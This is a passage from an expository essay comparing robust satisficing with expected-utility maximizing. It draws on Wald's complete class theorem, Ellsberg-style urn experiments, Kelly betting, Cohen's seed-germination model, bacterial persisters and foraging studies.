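Wald's complete class theorem, proved in 1947, seems to leave even less room for a rival to maximizing. A decision rule specifies an action for every set of data the agent might see. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. The theorem states that, under certain conditions, every undominated rule either minimizes expected loss for some prior probability distribution over the states or is a limit of rules that do.

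Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, explain the geometry behind it. With two states, each rule is a point on a graph whose axes show its expected loss in each state. The agent can reach any point on the line between two rules by randomizing between them, so the available points form a convex shape. An undominated rule is on the lower-left edge of this shape, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights of the two states, and with those weights no other rule has a lower expected loss. The proof requires, roughly, that the agent can randomize and that a series of better and better rules can't approach a limit that no rule reaches. Wald's version also required a strong form of continuity, according to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016).

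An agent who follows maximin picks C in the payoff table, and so would an expected utility maximizer who put the chance of state 3 above 0.6. Kuzmics (2017) concludes in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility, but always chooses as if she were maximizing it.

The agent only chooses as if it held the prior that would justify its choice. An agent that picks C may well think state 3 the least likely of the three, so we can't infer its beliefs or predict its next choice from that prior. In some problems the theorem also excludes nothing. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies choices between treatments where even unlimited data would leave the size of the effect uncertain, and shows that in its setting no rule, however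 eccentric, is dominated by any other. Whether a rule is dominated also depends on how loss is measured, so a rule that is undominated when only the threshold counts may be dominated when every unit counts. The theorem also assumes a list of states, so it has no bearing on unawareness.

### A standard or a procedure

Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. A utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one with the best consequences and still keep her promises without calculating the consequences. Similarly, an agent can accept expected utility as its standard and use satisficing as its method, because calculating takes a lot of effort or its estimates are poor.

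Mogensen and Thorstad point out that robust satisficing needs different support as a procedure than as a standard. A procedure needs a record of success. No such record exists for long-term policy, since nobody has yet seen the long-run results, so they think the rule's appeal there must come from intuitions about what a good standard would be. A retailer that changes its prices every week can collect a record, and the skin-care results are evidence of that sort.

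The difference also affects what an agent will do later. A maximizer that satisfices as a method will give up the method when it finds a better one, whereas an agent that satisfices on principle has no such reason to change. Schwartz and colleagues' norm is somewhere in between, since it applies mainly where probabilities are unavailable. They suggest that it might also apply in some cases where probabilities are known, such as a choice among several excellent colleges that have practically the same expected value but differ in how good they would be if things went wrong. A maximizer could accept that advice too, because it gives up almost no expected value by choosing the most robust of these colleges.

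### What a real rival would do

A single choice between A, B and C can't show whether an agent is maximizing or robustly satisficing, since each policy is best under some prior. Robust satisficing is a real rival to maximizing only if it leads an agent to choose an option that is best under no prior, or to make a series of choices that are not all best under any single prior.

In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022) describe a choice of the first type using a variant of Ellsberg's urns. One urn has 49 white and 51 black balls, and the other has 100 in an unknown mix. The agent can bet on white from the known urn, or on either color from the unknown one. Betting on the known urn gives a 49 percent chance of winning. No prior makes this the best bet, because under any prior at least one color in the unknown urn has a chance of 50 percent or more.

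An info-gap agent that needs a 45 percent chance of winning would pick the known urn, because that bet meets the threshold whatever is in the other urn. But the economist Howard Raiffa noticed in 1961 that tossing a coin to decide which color to bet on in the unknown urn gives a 50 percent chance for any mix. The coin toss is just as robust as the known urn, and its chance of winning is always one percentage point higher. Mogensen and Thorstad would let a robust satisficer rule out dominated options when several are robust enough, and an agent that did so would toss the coin, as would a maximizer who is unsure of the mix. An agent that still preferred the known urn would be following a real rival to maximizing, but it would be accepting a lower chance of winning.

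People do make such choices. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, ran an experiment with a similar pair of urns, in which the unknown one held green and yellow balls. Before seeing two draws with replacement from the unknown urn, subjects had to say how they would bet after each possible result. Green-then-yellow is as likely as yellow-then-green, whatever the mix. Someone who bets on green after one and yellow after the other is therefore in effect tossing a fair coin, and does better than someone who bets on the known urn after both. Yet 18 of the 27 subjects chose dominated plans, mostly by betting on the known urn after mixed draws. Neither expected utility nor the standard models of ambiguity aversion, including Gilboa and Schmeidler's and Hansen and Sargent's, allow this. The subjects may have been satisfied with the known urn's 49 percent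 chance, or they may not have noticed that they could get 50 percent from the unknown one. With only 27 subjects, the true share of people who choose this way could be from about 46 to 83 percent.

Whether an agent's choices reveal a rival to maximizing also depends on the options available. Suppose an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a cautious trader thinks the chance of 1 is between a quarter and three quarters. If she judges each trade by its lowest expected value, she will neither buy nor sell at any price between −0.5 and 0.5. A risk-neutral maximizer would be willing to stay out at only one price. But if the cautious trader has to place orders before she knows the price, she can do better than staying out over the whole range. Buying in the lower part and selling in the upper part would make her more on average, whatever the asset turns out to be worth. Greinecker and Kuzmics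 prove that with such orders, any choice a standard ambiguity-averse trader could make is also best for some expected utility maximizer with the same attitude to risk.

A series of choices reveals more. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether a person's choices fit all the axioms of expected utility under uncertainty together. An agent that follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can also fail such a test, so failing it doesn't prove that an agent satisfices. An observer could detect a threshold by changing only how much the agent needs, while keeping its beliefs and the payoffs fixed. In the payoff table, an info-gap agent switches from B to C when its need falls from 50 to 40, while a maximizer of the listed utilities chooses A in both cases.

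A maximizer with a one-step utility function would also respond to a change in its needs. To distinguish it from a robust satisficer, the observer could return to plans X and Y and tell the agent that its estimate of 50 is probably wrong by hundreds, without saying in which direction. A maximizer would switch to Y. An info-gap agent's estimate and distances wouldn't have changed, so it would stay with X unless it redrew its error sets to reflect which errors were likely. If it stayed with X, it would be a true rival to the maximizer but would be making the worse choice.

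## Why hedging pays when gains and losses compound

An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth prefers policy B to policy A because it dislikes risk. Compounding gives a different reason to hedge, which applies even to plants, though they have no attitude to risk. When each result multiplies what the previous one left, the option with the highest average return can lead almost certainly to ruin.

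### Kelly's bet

Suppose a gambler has a 60 percent chance of winning each bet at even money. Each dollar he stakes returns $1.20 on average, so he maximizes his average wealth by staking everything every time. After 100 bets, his average wealth is about 83 million times what he started with. But he is left with nothing unless he wins all 100 bets, and the chance of that is less than one in 10<sup>22</sup>.

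If he instead stakes a fraction f of his wealth each time, a win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After N bets with W wins and L losses, his wealth has grown by a factor of

(1 + f)<sup>W</sup> × (1 − f)<sup>L</sup>.

The logarithm of this factor, divided by N, is

(W/N) ln(1 + f) + (L/N) ln(1 − f).

Over many bets the share of wins settles near 0.6, so this approaches

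0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is the long-run growth rate, the average logarithm of the factor by which wealth multiplies each period. It is highest where its slope is zero, which requires 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f). Solving for f gives f = 0.2.

| Share of wealth staked | Average change per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
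| 10% | +2% | +1.5% | 450 |
| 20% | +4% | +2.0% | 749 |
| 40% | +8% | −0.2% | 78 |
| 50% | +10% | −3.3% | 3 |
| 100% | +20% | ruin | 0 |

If two gamblers repeatedly take the same favorable bet, the one who stakes half his wealth each time ends up with more on average than the one who stakes a fifth. But that average comes from a few very lucky runs, and he almost certainly goes broke.

This way of sizing bets comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes the best fraction of his money will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He argued that this result depends on reinvestment, not on how much the gambler values money. A gambler who could bet only one dollar a week and couldn't reinvest his winnings should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest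 expected return.

### Cohen's seeds

Annual plants face a similar tradeoff. Their seeds can germinate this year or stay dormant in the soil, and a seedling that comes up in a drought dies without leaving any seeds. In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, Cohen (1966) worked out what fraction should germinate to maximize long-run growth.

Say half of all years are good. A germinated seed yields 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed survives to the next year with probability 0.8. If a fraction g germinates, the number of seeds multiplies by 10g + 0.8(1 − g) = 0.8 + 9.2g in a good year and by 0.8(1 − g) in a bad one. The long-run growth rate is therefore

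0.5 ln(0.8 + 9.2g) + 0.5 ln[0.8(1 − g)].

The slope is zero where 9.2/(0.8 + 9.2g) = 1/(1 − g), which gives g = 8.4/18.4, or about 0.46.

| Fraction germinating | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Average factor | Long-run factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 2.64 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| 0.46 | 5.00 | 0.43 | 2.72 | 1.47 |
| 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.16 | 4.16 | 1.14 |
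| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The long-run growth factor is the geometric mean of the good-year and bad-year factors. If every seed germinates, the average factor is highest, at 5, but the first bad year wipes out the lineage. The chance of 20 good years in a row is about one in a million. Germinating 46 percent of the seeds cuts the average almost in half, to 2.7, but the lineage grows by about 47 percent a year over the long run.

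Maximin would give the plant terrible advice. The result in a bad year is best if no seeds germinate, and the population then shrinks by a fifth every year until it is gone. Hedging for growth takes a good deal of risk. With a chance p of a good year, a yield of Y and a survival chance of s, the best fraction is

p − (1 − p)s/(Y − s),

provided this lies between 0 and 1. If the yield is large, the second term almost vanishes. The plant should then germinate a fraction close to the chance of a good year, as Rees (1994) notes, a prediction that field biologists have since tested.

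For hedging to help, the bad years also have to be bad enough. If a germinated seed left half a seed on average in a bad year instead of none, full germination would maximize both average and long-run growth.

### Hedging and reading cues

Biologists call this bet-hedging and distinguish two forms. In diversified bet-hedging, a parent spreads its offspring across different types, as the plant does when some seeds germinate and others wait. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual takes the same safe course. For example, a drought-resistant plant's seeds might all germinate and each produce 3 seeds in a good year and 1 in a bad year. Its average is only 2, but its long-run factor is √3, or about 1.73, which is higher than the 1.47 of the plant that keeps some seeds dormant.

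Plasticity is an alternative to both forms of hedging. A plastic organism changes what it does in response to a cue, such as early rain. If a cue predicted good years perfectly, the original plant could germinate all its seeds in those years and none in the others. This information would raise its average to 5.4 and its long-run factor to about 2.83, so it wouldn't give up any average return. Variation among offspring is therefore weak evidence of hedging until researchers rule out that the offspring were responding to different cues.

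Real cues are unreliable, so it pays to combine following the cue with hedging. If the cue is right 80 percent of the time, the plant should germinate about 78 percent of its seeds after a good sign and 13 percent after a bad one. Its long-run growth factor then rises from 1.47 to 1.79. The growth rate rises by about 0.193, which equals the information the cue carries about the coming year, measured in natural logarithms. Kelly's paper had found the same equality for a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire.

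But gathering information takes resources. In 2005, Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler modelled a population of genetically identical cells in an environment that switches between several conditions. Each type of cell grows fastest in one condition. Cells can either sense the condition and switch to the matching type, or switch at random. Sensing requires machinery that constantly slows growth by an amount c. Random switching doesn't need this machinery, but it keeps some cells in the wrong type, and after each change the few cells that suit the new condition need time to multiply.

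The best random switching rate from one type to another is the chance that the second type's condition comes next, divided by the average duration of the current one. If every condition lasts a time τ on average, the right type outgrows the others by Δ, and sensing cells respond almost at once, then sensing is better when

c < (1/τ)[1 + ln(Δτ/2) + I].

Here I is the entropy of the sequence of conditions, which measures how hard it is to predict which one comes next. Suppose two conditions alternate, so that I is zero, and Δ is 1 per hour. If each condition lasts 100 hours, sensing is worthwhile if it lowers the growth rate by up to about 0.049 per hour. If each lasts 1,000 hours, the limit falls to about 0.007, because the cells rarely need the sensor.

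Unpredictability raises the limit. If any of eight conditions is equally likely to come next, the limit at 100 hours goes from 0.049 to about 0.070. So random hedging competes best with sensing where changes are rare, which doesn't mean they are hard to predict. This is some reason not to expect capable agents to hedge a great deal. An agent that can easily observe its surroundings should often do that instead, and hedge only against what it can't observe in time.

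### Risks that strike everyone together

Cohen's result depends on a bad year killing every seedling at once, a condition people often miss. Suppose instead that each seedling's success depends on its own patch of ground, and each patch independently has a 50 percent chance of being good each year. Each seed faces the same odds as before, but in a large population about half the seedlings now succeed every year, so a lineage that germinates all its seeds multiplies by 5 every year. A lineage that germinates 46 percent multiplies by only 2.7 and gets almost no benefit from hedging.

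Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that selection favours less aversion to independent risks than to risks that all individuals share. The growth rate of a large population is

Σ<sub>s</sub> π<sub>s</sub> ln m<sub>s</sub>,

where π<sub>s</sub> is the probability of a shared condition s, such as a drought, and m<sub>s</sub> is the average number of offspring per individual in that condition. Independent luck averages out within m<sub>s</sub>, before the logarithm applies. Shared luck doesn't, so a single condition with m<sub>s</sub> = 0 is fatal.

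When growth compounds, selection can favour choices that look foolish for the individual. Suppose one gamble gives each member of a lineage a half chance of ten offspring and otherwise none, with all members succeeding or failing together. Another gives each member an independent half chance of nine. Any individual who wants many offspring should prefer the first gamble. But a lineage that takes the second multiplies by 4.5 every generation, while one that takes the first soon dies out. Robson concludes that selection can violate expected utility theory in this way, at least if we apply the theory to the individual's own gambles. The lineage still maximizes an expected value, the expected logarithm of its growth.

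Lo and Zhang (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*, model individuals that can't reason and simply behave as their parents did. The behavior with the highest long-run growth still takes over the population. The logarithm comes from the shared risk rather than from anyone's preferences.

Robson (2001) recounts an example from Cooper and Kaplan, in which animals turn white or stay dark before each winter. White animals survive only snowy winters, and dark ones survive only clear winters. If 30 percent of winters are snowy, then in the best lineage each animal turns white with probability 0.3. Cooper and Kaplan thought the white animals must be altruists, since each could raise its chance of survival from 30 to 70 percent by staying dark. The biologist Alan Grafen disagreed, because only 30 percent of the population survives a snowy winter, so each surviving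 white animal's share of the population grows by a factor of 1/0.3. This makes a white animal's expected share the same as a dark animal's.

In another of Robson's examples, due to Theodore Bergstrom, squirrels must decide how many nuts to store. Squirrels that store enough for a long winter have a one-half chance of surviving the autumn, because gathering is dangerous. The others have a three-quarters chance but starve if the winter is long. If one winter in a hundred is long, long-run growth is highest when only 3 percent of squirrels prepare for it, and 1.5 percent of the population then survives a long winter. Maximizing growth therefore avoids extinction but can still lose nearly the whole population. A robust satisficer that needed a tenth of the population to survive any winter would have 20 percent of the squirrels prepare.

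*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes shared risks that change birth and death rates from shared disasters that suddenly cut the population, and finds that ordinary expected utility describes the best response to the first kind. The special aversion to shared risk therefore seems to apply mainly to sudden losses.

### Does the argument apply to a single agent?

A lineage that grows more slowly than its rivals shrinks toward zero as a share of the population, whatever its members prefer. An investor with one fortune and one lifetime is in a different position, and economists have argued for decades about whether she should also maximize growth.

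The economist Paul Samuelson thought that she should maximize growth only if her utility is logarithmic. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971, reprinted 2011), he argued that maximizing growth need not come close to maximizing expected utility, even over a long sequence. In the 60 percent bet, for example, the best stake is about 10 percent if utility is −1 divided by final wealth, and everything if utility is wealth itself, however many bets follow.

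In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), Samuelson accepted that the growth maximizer will very probably end up richer. But he didn't think this was reason enough for someone with different tastes for risk to maximize growth.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing*, defends Kelly betting but agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He describes a simulation in which investors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected return of 14 percent. Across 1,000 runs, the median Kelly investor finished with $17,269, and 166 runs ended above $100,000. But 130 runs ended with no gain, and the unluckiest investor had $18 left. Investors who staked half as much had a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145.

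*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance with the Geometric Mean Strategy* argues that the long run can also be very long for risky ventures. With the 60 percent bet, a gambler who stakes 20 percent of his money each time needs about a thousand bets to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10 percent.

The physicist Ole Peters makes the much bolder claim that agents maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*, considers a coin toss that adds 50 percent to your wealth on heads and takes away 40 percent on tails. The expected gain is 5 percent per toss, but one head and one tail multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10 percent over two tosses, or about 5 percent per toss. Peters argues that economists have wrongly treated wealth as ergodic, which would mean that its average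 over time equals its expected value. He says an expected value describes many parallel copies of a person instead of one person over time. In his theory, called ergodicity economics, the same agent looks risk-averse when wealth multiplies and risk-neutral when it adds up, with no change in psychology.

Critics reply that expected utility theory never needed the assumption Peters attacks. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) argue in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that the theory ranks probability distributions, even for a choice someone makes only once, and doesn't require anyone to receive the average. They also give an example where the growth rate is a bad guide. You start with $10,000 and play three rounds. Process A divides your wealth by 1,000 each round. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10<sup>200,000</sup>. A has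 the higher growth rate because B's rare disaster is so severe. But A leaves you with less than a cent, while B has a more than 99.9 percent chance of leaving you with $10 million. Three rounds are far too few for the growth rate to describe the likely outcome.

The two theories are also closer than their supporters sometimes suggest. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023), which favours the growth approach, says that we can think of maximizing growth as maximizing expected utility with a known utility function. The growth approach adds a prediction about which function people will use. A group in Copenhagen tested this by giving people about $150 and asking them to make 312 choices between gambles that added or subtracted fixed amounts, then repeating this with gambles that multiplied their wealth. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*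 reports that the subjects' choices shifted from roughly linear to roughly logarithmic utility, as Peters predicted. Doctor and colleagues object that the experimenters paid out on only ten randomly chosen rounds and capped the total, and that the multiplying gambles were harder to assess, which could have made people more cautious. The result supports the idea that people respond to compounding, but this rival explanation is also plausible.

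Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the theories on how much of one's wealth to put in stocks. If stocks return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20 percent, maximizing growth requires borrowing to invest 0.06/0.2<sup>2</sup> = 1.5 times one's wealth. An expected utility maximizer divides that figure by her relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. With a risk aversion of 3, she would invest half her wealth. Toda complains that the growth theory makes few other testable predictions and does not specify how much someone should spend along the way. "Pseudoscience" is too strong, since he grants that the stock formula is testable, and *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) has since extended the theory to games. But Samuelson was right on the main point. An individual can use compounding to work out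 what each stake will probably do to her wealth over time, but she still has to decide how much risk she is willing to take.

### Known odds and no threshold

Kelly's gambler and Cohen's plant both maximize a single quantity, long-run growth, under a single probability distribution, and a slightly faster-growing option always replaces a slower one. If capable agents hedged because gains and losses compound, they too would be maximizing rather than satisficing.

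The calculations also take the odds as given, and the results are sensitive to errors in them. If the gambler believes his chance of winning is 70 percent when it is really 60, he stakes 40 percent of his wealth and slowly loses money on a favourable bet. The growth he gives up equals the relative entropy between the true odds and his beliefs, the same measure of distance that Hansen and Sargent use to penalize their imaginary opponent. Kussell and Leibler found a similar loss of growth in cells whose switching rates fit the wrong environment.

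Many investors stake half of what Kelly's formula recommends, which gives some protection. The overconfident gambler would then stake 20 percent, exactly the right amount. If he had correctly believed his chance of winning was 60 percent, he would have staked 10 percent and kept about three-quarters of the possible growth. Whether he should halve his stake or cut it by a third depends on how wrong his odds might be, which can't be worked out from compounding alone. *Stochastic factors can matter* (2025) treats this as a separate problem and applies a worst-case rule to growth, looking for the portfolio with the highest growth rate under the worst distribution in a set.

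## What plants, microbes and foraging animals do

Unlike an investor, a plant can hedge without estimating the odds or guessing how wrong its estimate might be. Over many generations, lineages that hold back too many or too few seeds fall behind the rest, so selection can tune the fraction they hold back. Biologists have good evidence that it has done so in a few closely studied cases. They have much weaker evidence of satisficing, because the behavior cited as evidence for it also fits several kinds of maximizing.

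### Seeds in the Sonoran Desert

Winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert sprout after the cool-season rains, set seed in spring and die. Seeds that don't sprout can wait in the soil for a later year. In 2007, the ecologist D. Lawrence Venable used 22 years of records on ten species to test whether the waiting seeds are a hedge against bad years. For each species, he multiplied the share of seedlings that survived to reproduce by the number of seeds each survivor left, then measured how much the result varied between years. Species with more variable success germinated a smaller fraction of their seeds on average, as Cohen's model implies. Their success also tended to depend most on rainfall, a risk that all the seedlings share.

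Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation across species tests only the direction of the prediction. If all ten held back twice as many seeds as predicted, the correlation could be just as strong.

In 2014, Jennifer Gremer and Venable built population models for 12 species and worked out which germination fraction no competing strategy could beat. The predictions matched the observed fractions well, but only when the models included crowding, which Cohen's model leaves out. In the earlier example of Cohen's model, a seedling yields 10 seeds in a good year however many others come up. If crowding cut that to 4, the best fraction to germinate would fall from 46 percent to about 38 percent. The population would then double in good years and halve in bad ones, which is more realistic than growing by 47 percent a year forever.

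A test on the Californian wildflower *Clarkia xantiana* had a different result. Researchers monitored 20 populations for 15 years and ran germination experiments in the field for three years. Delayed germination raised long-run growth in only seven of the populations, and the model's optimal germination fractions were two to five times the observed ones. The model did not include crowding, which may explain part of the gap. Seeds may also delay germination for reasons that have little to do with bad years, such as avoiding competition with their siblings.

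Some of the variation in germination is a response to cues rather than hedging. Gremer, Kimball and Venable, in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, modeled both cue response and hedging for 12 species. They found that plants gain a good deal by timing germination to suit conditions, but that the timing is imperfect enough for hedging to be worthwhile too. In theory, this mixture is best for an organism with an unreliable signal.

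### Bacteria that stop growing

A plant that keeps half its seeds dormant loses many potential offspring in good years, but bacteria can hedge and lose almost none. When an antibiotic kills a population of genetically identical *Escherichia coli*, a few cells survive. Their descendants are as vulnerable as the original population was, so the survivors aren't resistant mutants. These "persisters" make up about one cell in a million in a fast-growing population, according to work by Balaban and colleagues cited in *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*.

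That work, from 2004, shows that persisters had already been growing slowly or not at all before the antibiotic arrived. The researchers trapped single cells in narrow grooves under a microscope, let them grow, and gave them ampicillin for five hours. They then washed the drug out and traced each survivor back through the film to see how it had behaved before treatment. Ordinary strains produce too few persisters to catch this way, so the researchers used mutants that produce far more.

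In one of these mutants, the drug killed normal cells exponentially with a time constant of 25 minutes, and persisters with a time constant of six hours. After five hours, about six in a million normal cells would still be alive, compared with 43 percent of the persisters.

Keeping one cell in a million idle slows a bacterial population's growth by about a millionth. If a drug then kills all the other cells, the idle ones can restore the population to its old size in 20 doublings, which takes *E. coli* about seven hours under good conditions. Because this hedge slows growth so little, it is probably worthwhile at least sometimes.

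The films don't show that selection produced persistence for this reason, though, and the researchers suggested it only as a possibility. In one of their two mutants, the dormant cells also formed when the population ran short of food, so those cells were at least partly a response to the shortage. Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, find the case for an adaptation compelling because theory links the best rate of switching to how often the environment changes. This link makes the explanation coherent, but it would be more convincing if someone had measured how often bacteria met antibiotics during their evolution.

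### A hedge that evolved in the laboratory

In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) watched bet hedging evolve from scratch. They grew 12 lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in broth that alternated between still and shaken over 16 rounds. Each round lasted until some cells formed colonies that looked different from those of the type that had started it. They then discarded the old type and started the next round from a single colony of a new type. An immune system has a similar effect when it learns to recognize and kill the most common strain of an infection.

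At first, each new look came from a new mutation. In the ninth round, two of the 12 lines each produced a strain whose cells switched at random between having a thick outer capsule and having none. Cells with a capsule mostly formed opaque colonies, and cells without one mostly formed translucent colonies, so a switching strain could produce a new look every time without a new mutation. Both strains lasted through the remaining seven rounds. Switching never evolved in the control lines, where the researchers always kept the original look.

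With 12 lines and 12 controls, a result of two against none could easily be chance (p = 0.48). The follow-up tests are better evidence. Beaumont and colleagues repeated one round many times, and switching evolved in 3 of 36 populations descended from one switcher's immediate ancestor but in none of 138 descended from the original strain (p = 0.008). They also sequenced this switcher and found nine mutations. Adding the ninth mutation to the immediate ancestor caused switching, and removing it from the switcher stopped the switching. The same mutation made the original strain switch too, but gave it no advantage, so the mutation's benefit depended on the earlier ones.

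To find out why the switcher lasted, the researchers put it through the regime again but ignored the new appearances it produced by switching. New mutants then drove it to extinction every time. It had therefore survived by switching, even though the mutation first became common because it helped its carriers outcompete their immediate ancestor in still broth.

The regime was extreme, however. It selected against whichever type was most common, which droughts don't do. It also founded each round from one colony, so the switcher didn't have to compete with faster-growing strains, and this removed most of the disadvantage of hedging. Beaumont and colleagues acknowledge that non-switching strains would otherwise have eliminated it. Rainey and colleagues describe later simulations in which switchers could still spread when they were rare and grew more slowly, and under less strict rules. But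 they mention an experiment that put *Salmonella* through seven rounds of alternating selection without producing a switcher, and they suspect that a changing environment may not be enough by itself to produce one.

### How much of the evidence is strong

In 2011, the biologist Andrew Simons reviewed more than 100 studies of possible bet-hedging, covering 16 phyla. He graded the evidence in six steps, which *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* lists in order of strength:

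1. a description of a trait that might be a hedge
2. measurements of how much the relevant conditions vary
3. a genetic basis for the variation in the trait
4. effects of that variation on survival or reproduction
5. an experiment in which hedging raises long-run growth in a changing environment
6. a match between the amount of hedging and the predicted best amount.

Most of the studies were in the weaker grades. The fruit-fly paper's evidence falls in the first three, by its own classification. Individual flies differ in how strongly light attracts them, and the amount of variation differs between strains from Finland and Kenya, where light and temperature fluctuate by different amounts. Hedging would produce this pattern, but nobody has shown that the variation helps the flies.

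Some plausible examples of hedging fail when tested. Annual killifish live in pools that dry up, and their eggs survive in the mud, much like desert seeds. The eggs develop at different rates. If this variation were a hedge, it should be greater where the pools are less predictable, but *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* reports no such link.

The claim that hedging is everywhere in nature rests mostly on traits that look like hedges. The Sonoran annuals are one of the few cases where biologists have compared the amount of hedging with a prediction, and these plants seem to hedge by close to the best amount. That supports hedging but counts slightly against satisficing, since a plant that needed only to persist could do so with many different germination fractions.

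### Animals that stay too long

The best-known biological evidence for satisficing comes from animals that feed in patches, such as bees on flower stalks. A patch yields less as the animal depletes it. According to the ecologist Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, an animal that maximizes its average rate of food intake should leave a patch when its intake rate there falls to the average it can get from the whole habitat, including travel time.

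Suppose a patch holds 100 units of food, an animal finds 100 × (1 − exp(−t/10)) of them in t minutes, and the trip to the next patch takes 10 minutes. The animal gets the most food per minute, including travel time, if it stays in each patch for about 11.5 minutes.

| Length of stay | Food per minute, including travel | Loss compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 minutes (half the best) | 2.77 | 13% |
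| 11.5 minutes (the best) | 3.18 | none |
| 13.8 minutes (20% longer) | 3.15 | 1% |
| 17.2 minutes (50% longer) | 3.02 | 5% |

Carmel and Ben-Haim collected 26 field and laboratory studies that compared observed stays with the theorem's predictions. The animals stayed longer than predicted in 19 studies and about as long as predicted in four. The other three studies fitted neither the theorem nor the robust-satisficing model. The species ranged from bumblebees and wasps to armadillos, bats and pigeons, so overstaying isn't limited to one kind of animal.

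The two models disagree only when the current patch looks worse than average, plenty of time remains for feeding, and the animal doesn't need much food to survive. Carmel and Ben-Haim could check the first two conditions reasonably well, but they acknowledge that they could not quantify the third, so they inferred it from signs that the animals were living comfortably. Some of the laboratory animals had unlimited food outside the trials, others were at 80 to 90 percent of their original weight, and no study reported a death.

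This is thin evidence for the quantity the whole model depends on. Experimenters often keep animals below their normal weight so that they will be hungry enough to work for food. As long as nobody measures the need, the model can fit almost any result, because an animal that overstayed may have needed little and one that left on time may have needed a lot. A better test would be to make some of the animals hungrier and see whether they move on sooner, as the model predicts.

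Sorting whole studies into three groups also hides some detail. For example, Carmel and Ben-Haim counted a study of great tits as support for satisficing, although the average stay matched the theorem in five experiments and was 20 to 50 percent too long in seven. They also counted a study of parasitoid wasps that spent too long in poor patches, but the wasps did so less as they gained experience, which looks more like learning than satisficing.

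### What the ants were maximizing

Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill raised a more basic objection before this model existed, in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* (1993). They were answering the ecologist David Ward, who had proposed satisficing as a rival to optimal foraging. They replied that every living organism satisfices in the trivial sense of doing enough to stay alive. To claim more than that, a biologist has to specify the minimum an animal is trying to meet, and they thought Ward had no principled way of doing so.

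In one of Ward's examples, 63 percent of a population of ground squirrels chose the best diet. He took the other 37 percent as evidence against optimization, even though they reproduced less. Nonacs and Dill asked whether he would still call it satisficing if 99 percent chose the best diet. If the satisficing hypothesis predicts only that some animals will fall short of the optimum, hardly any observation could refute it.

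Ward had also cited Nonacs and Dill's experiments with *Lasius pallitarsis* ants. Colonies on a full-strength liquid diet had not grown statistically significantly faster than colonies on a half-strength one. Ward inferred that ants could satisfice by showing no preference between the two. But when Nonacs and Dill offered colonies both, the ants consistently preferred the stronger food. When two sites had equal food but one was dangerous, the ants preferred the safe one.

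In the most informative test, the site with richer food was also the more dangerous one. If the ants were maximizing calories, their use of the risky site should have depended on how much richer its food was, but Nonacs and Dill found no significant relation. They had separately measured how much a colony grows per load of each diet, and the expected difference in growth explained about 82 percent of the variation in the ants' choices. The ants used the two sites equally when the extra growth from the richer food roughly made up for the workers that died getting it.

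A biologist can make an optimizing model as hard to refute as a satisficing one by changing the quantity the animal supposedly maximizes until something fits. In the ant study, though, the growth measurements were independent of the choices they explained, and two simpler models, in which the ants maximize energy or minimize deaths, failed. The study is therefore good evidence that the ants maximize. Carmel and Ben-Haim later answered part of the objection by building a satisficing model that makes definite predictions, but their survey still leaves out the minimum need, which Nonacs and Dill had said satisficing requires.

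### Other reasons to stay

Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, also surveyed 26 studies, 24 of which Carmel and Ben-Haim later reused, and found the same tendency to stay too long. Because the errors were mostly in one direction, Nonacs suspected a systematic bias in the theorem, which assumes that animals maximize only their net rate of energy intake. He simulated animals that instead maximize survival or reproduction and whose behavior depends on their reserves and the danger of predators. These animals consistently stayed longer than the theorem predicts, perhaps because, for a well-fed animal, the extra food elsewhere is not worth the danger.

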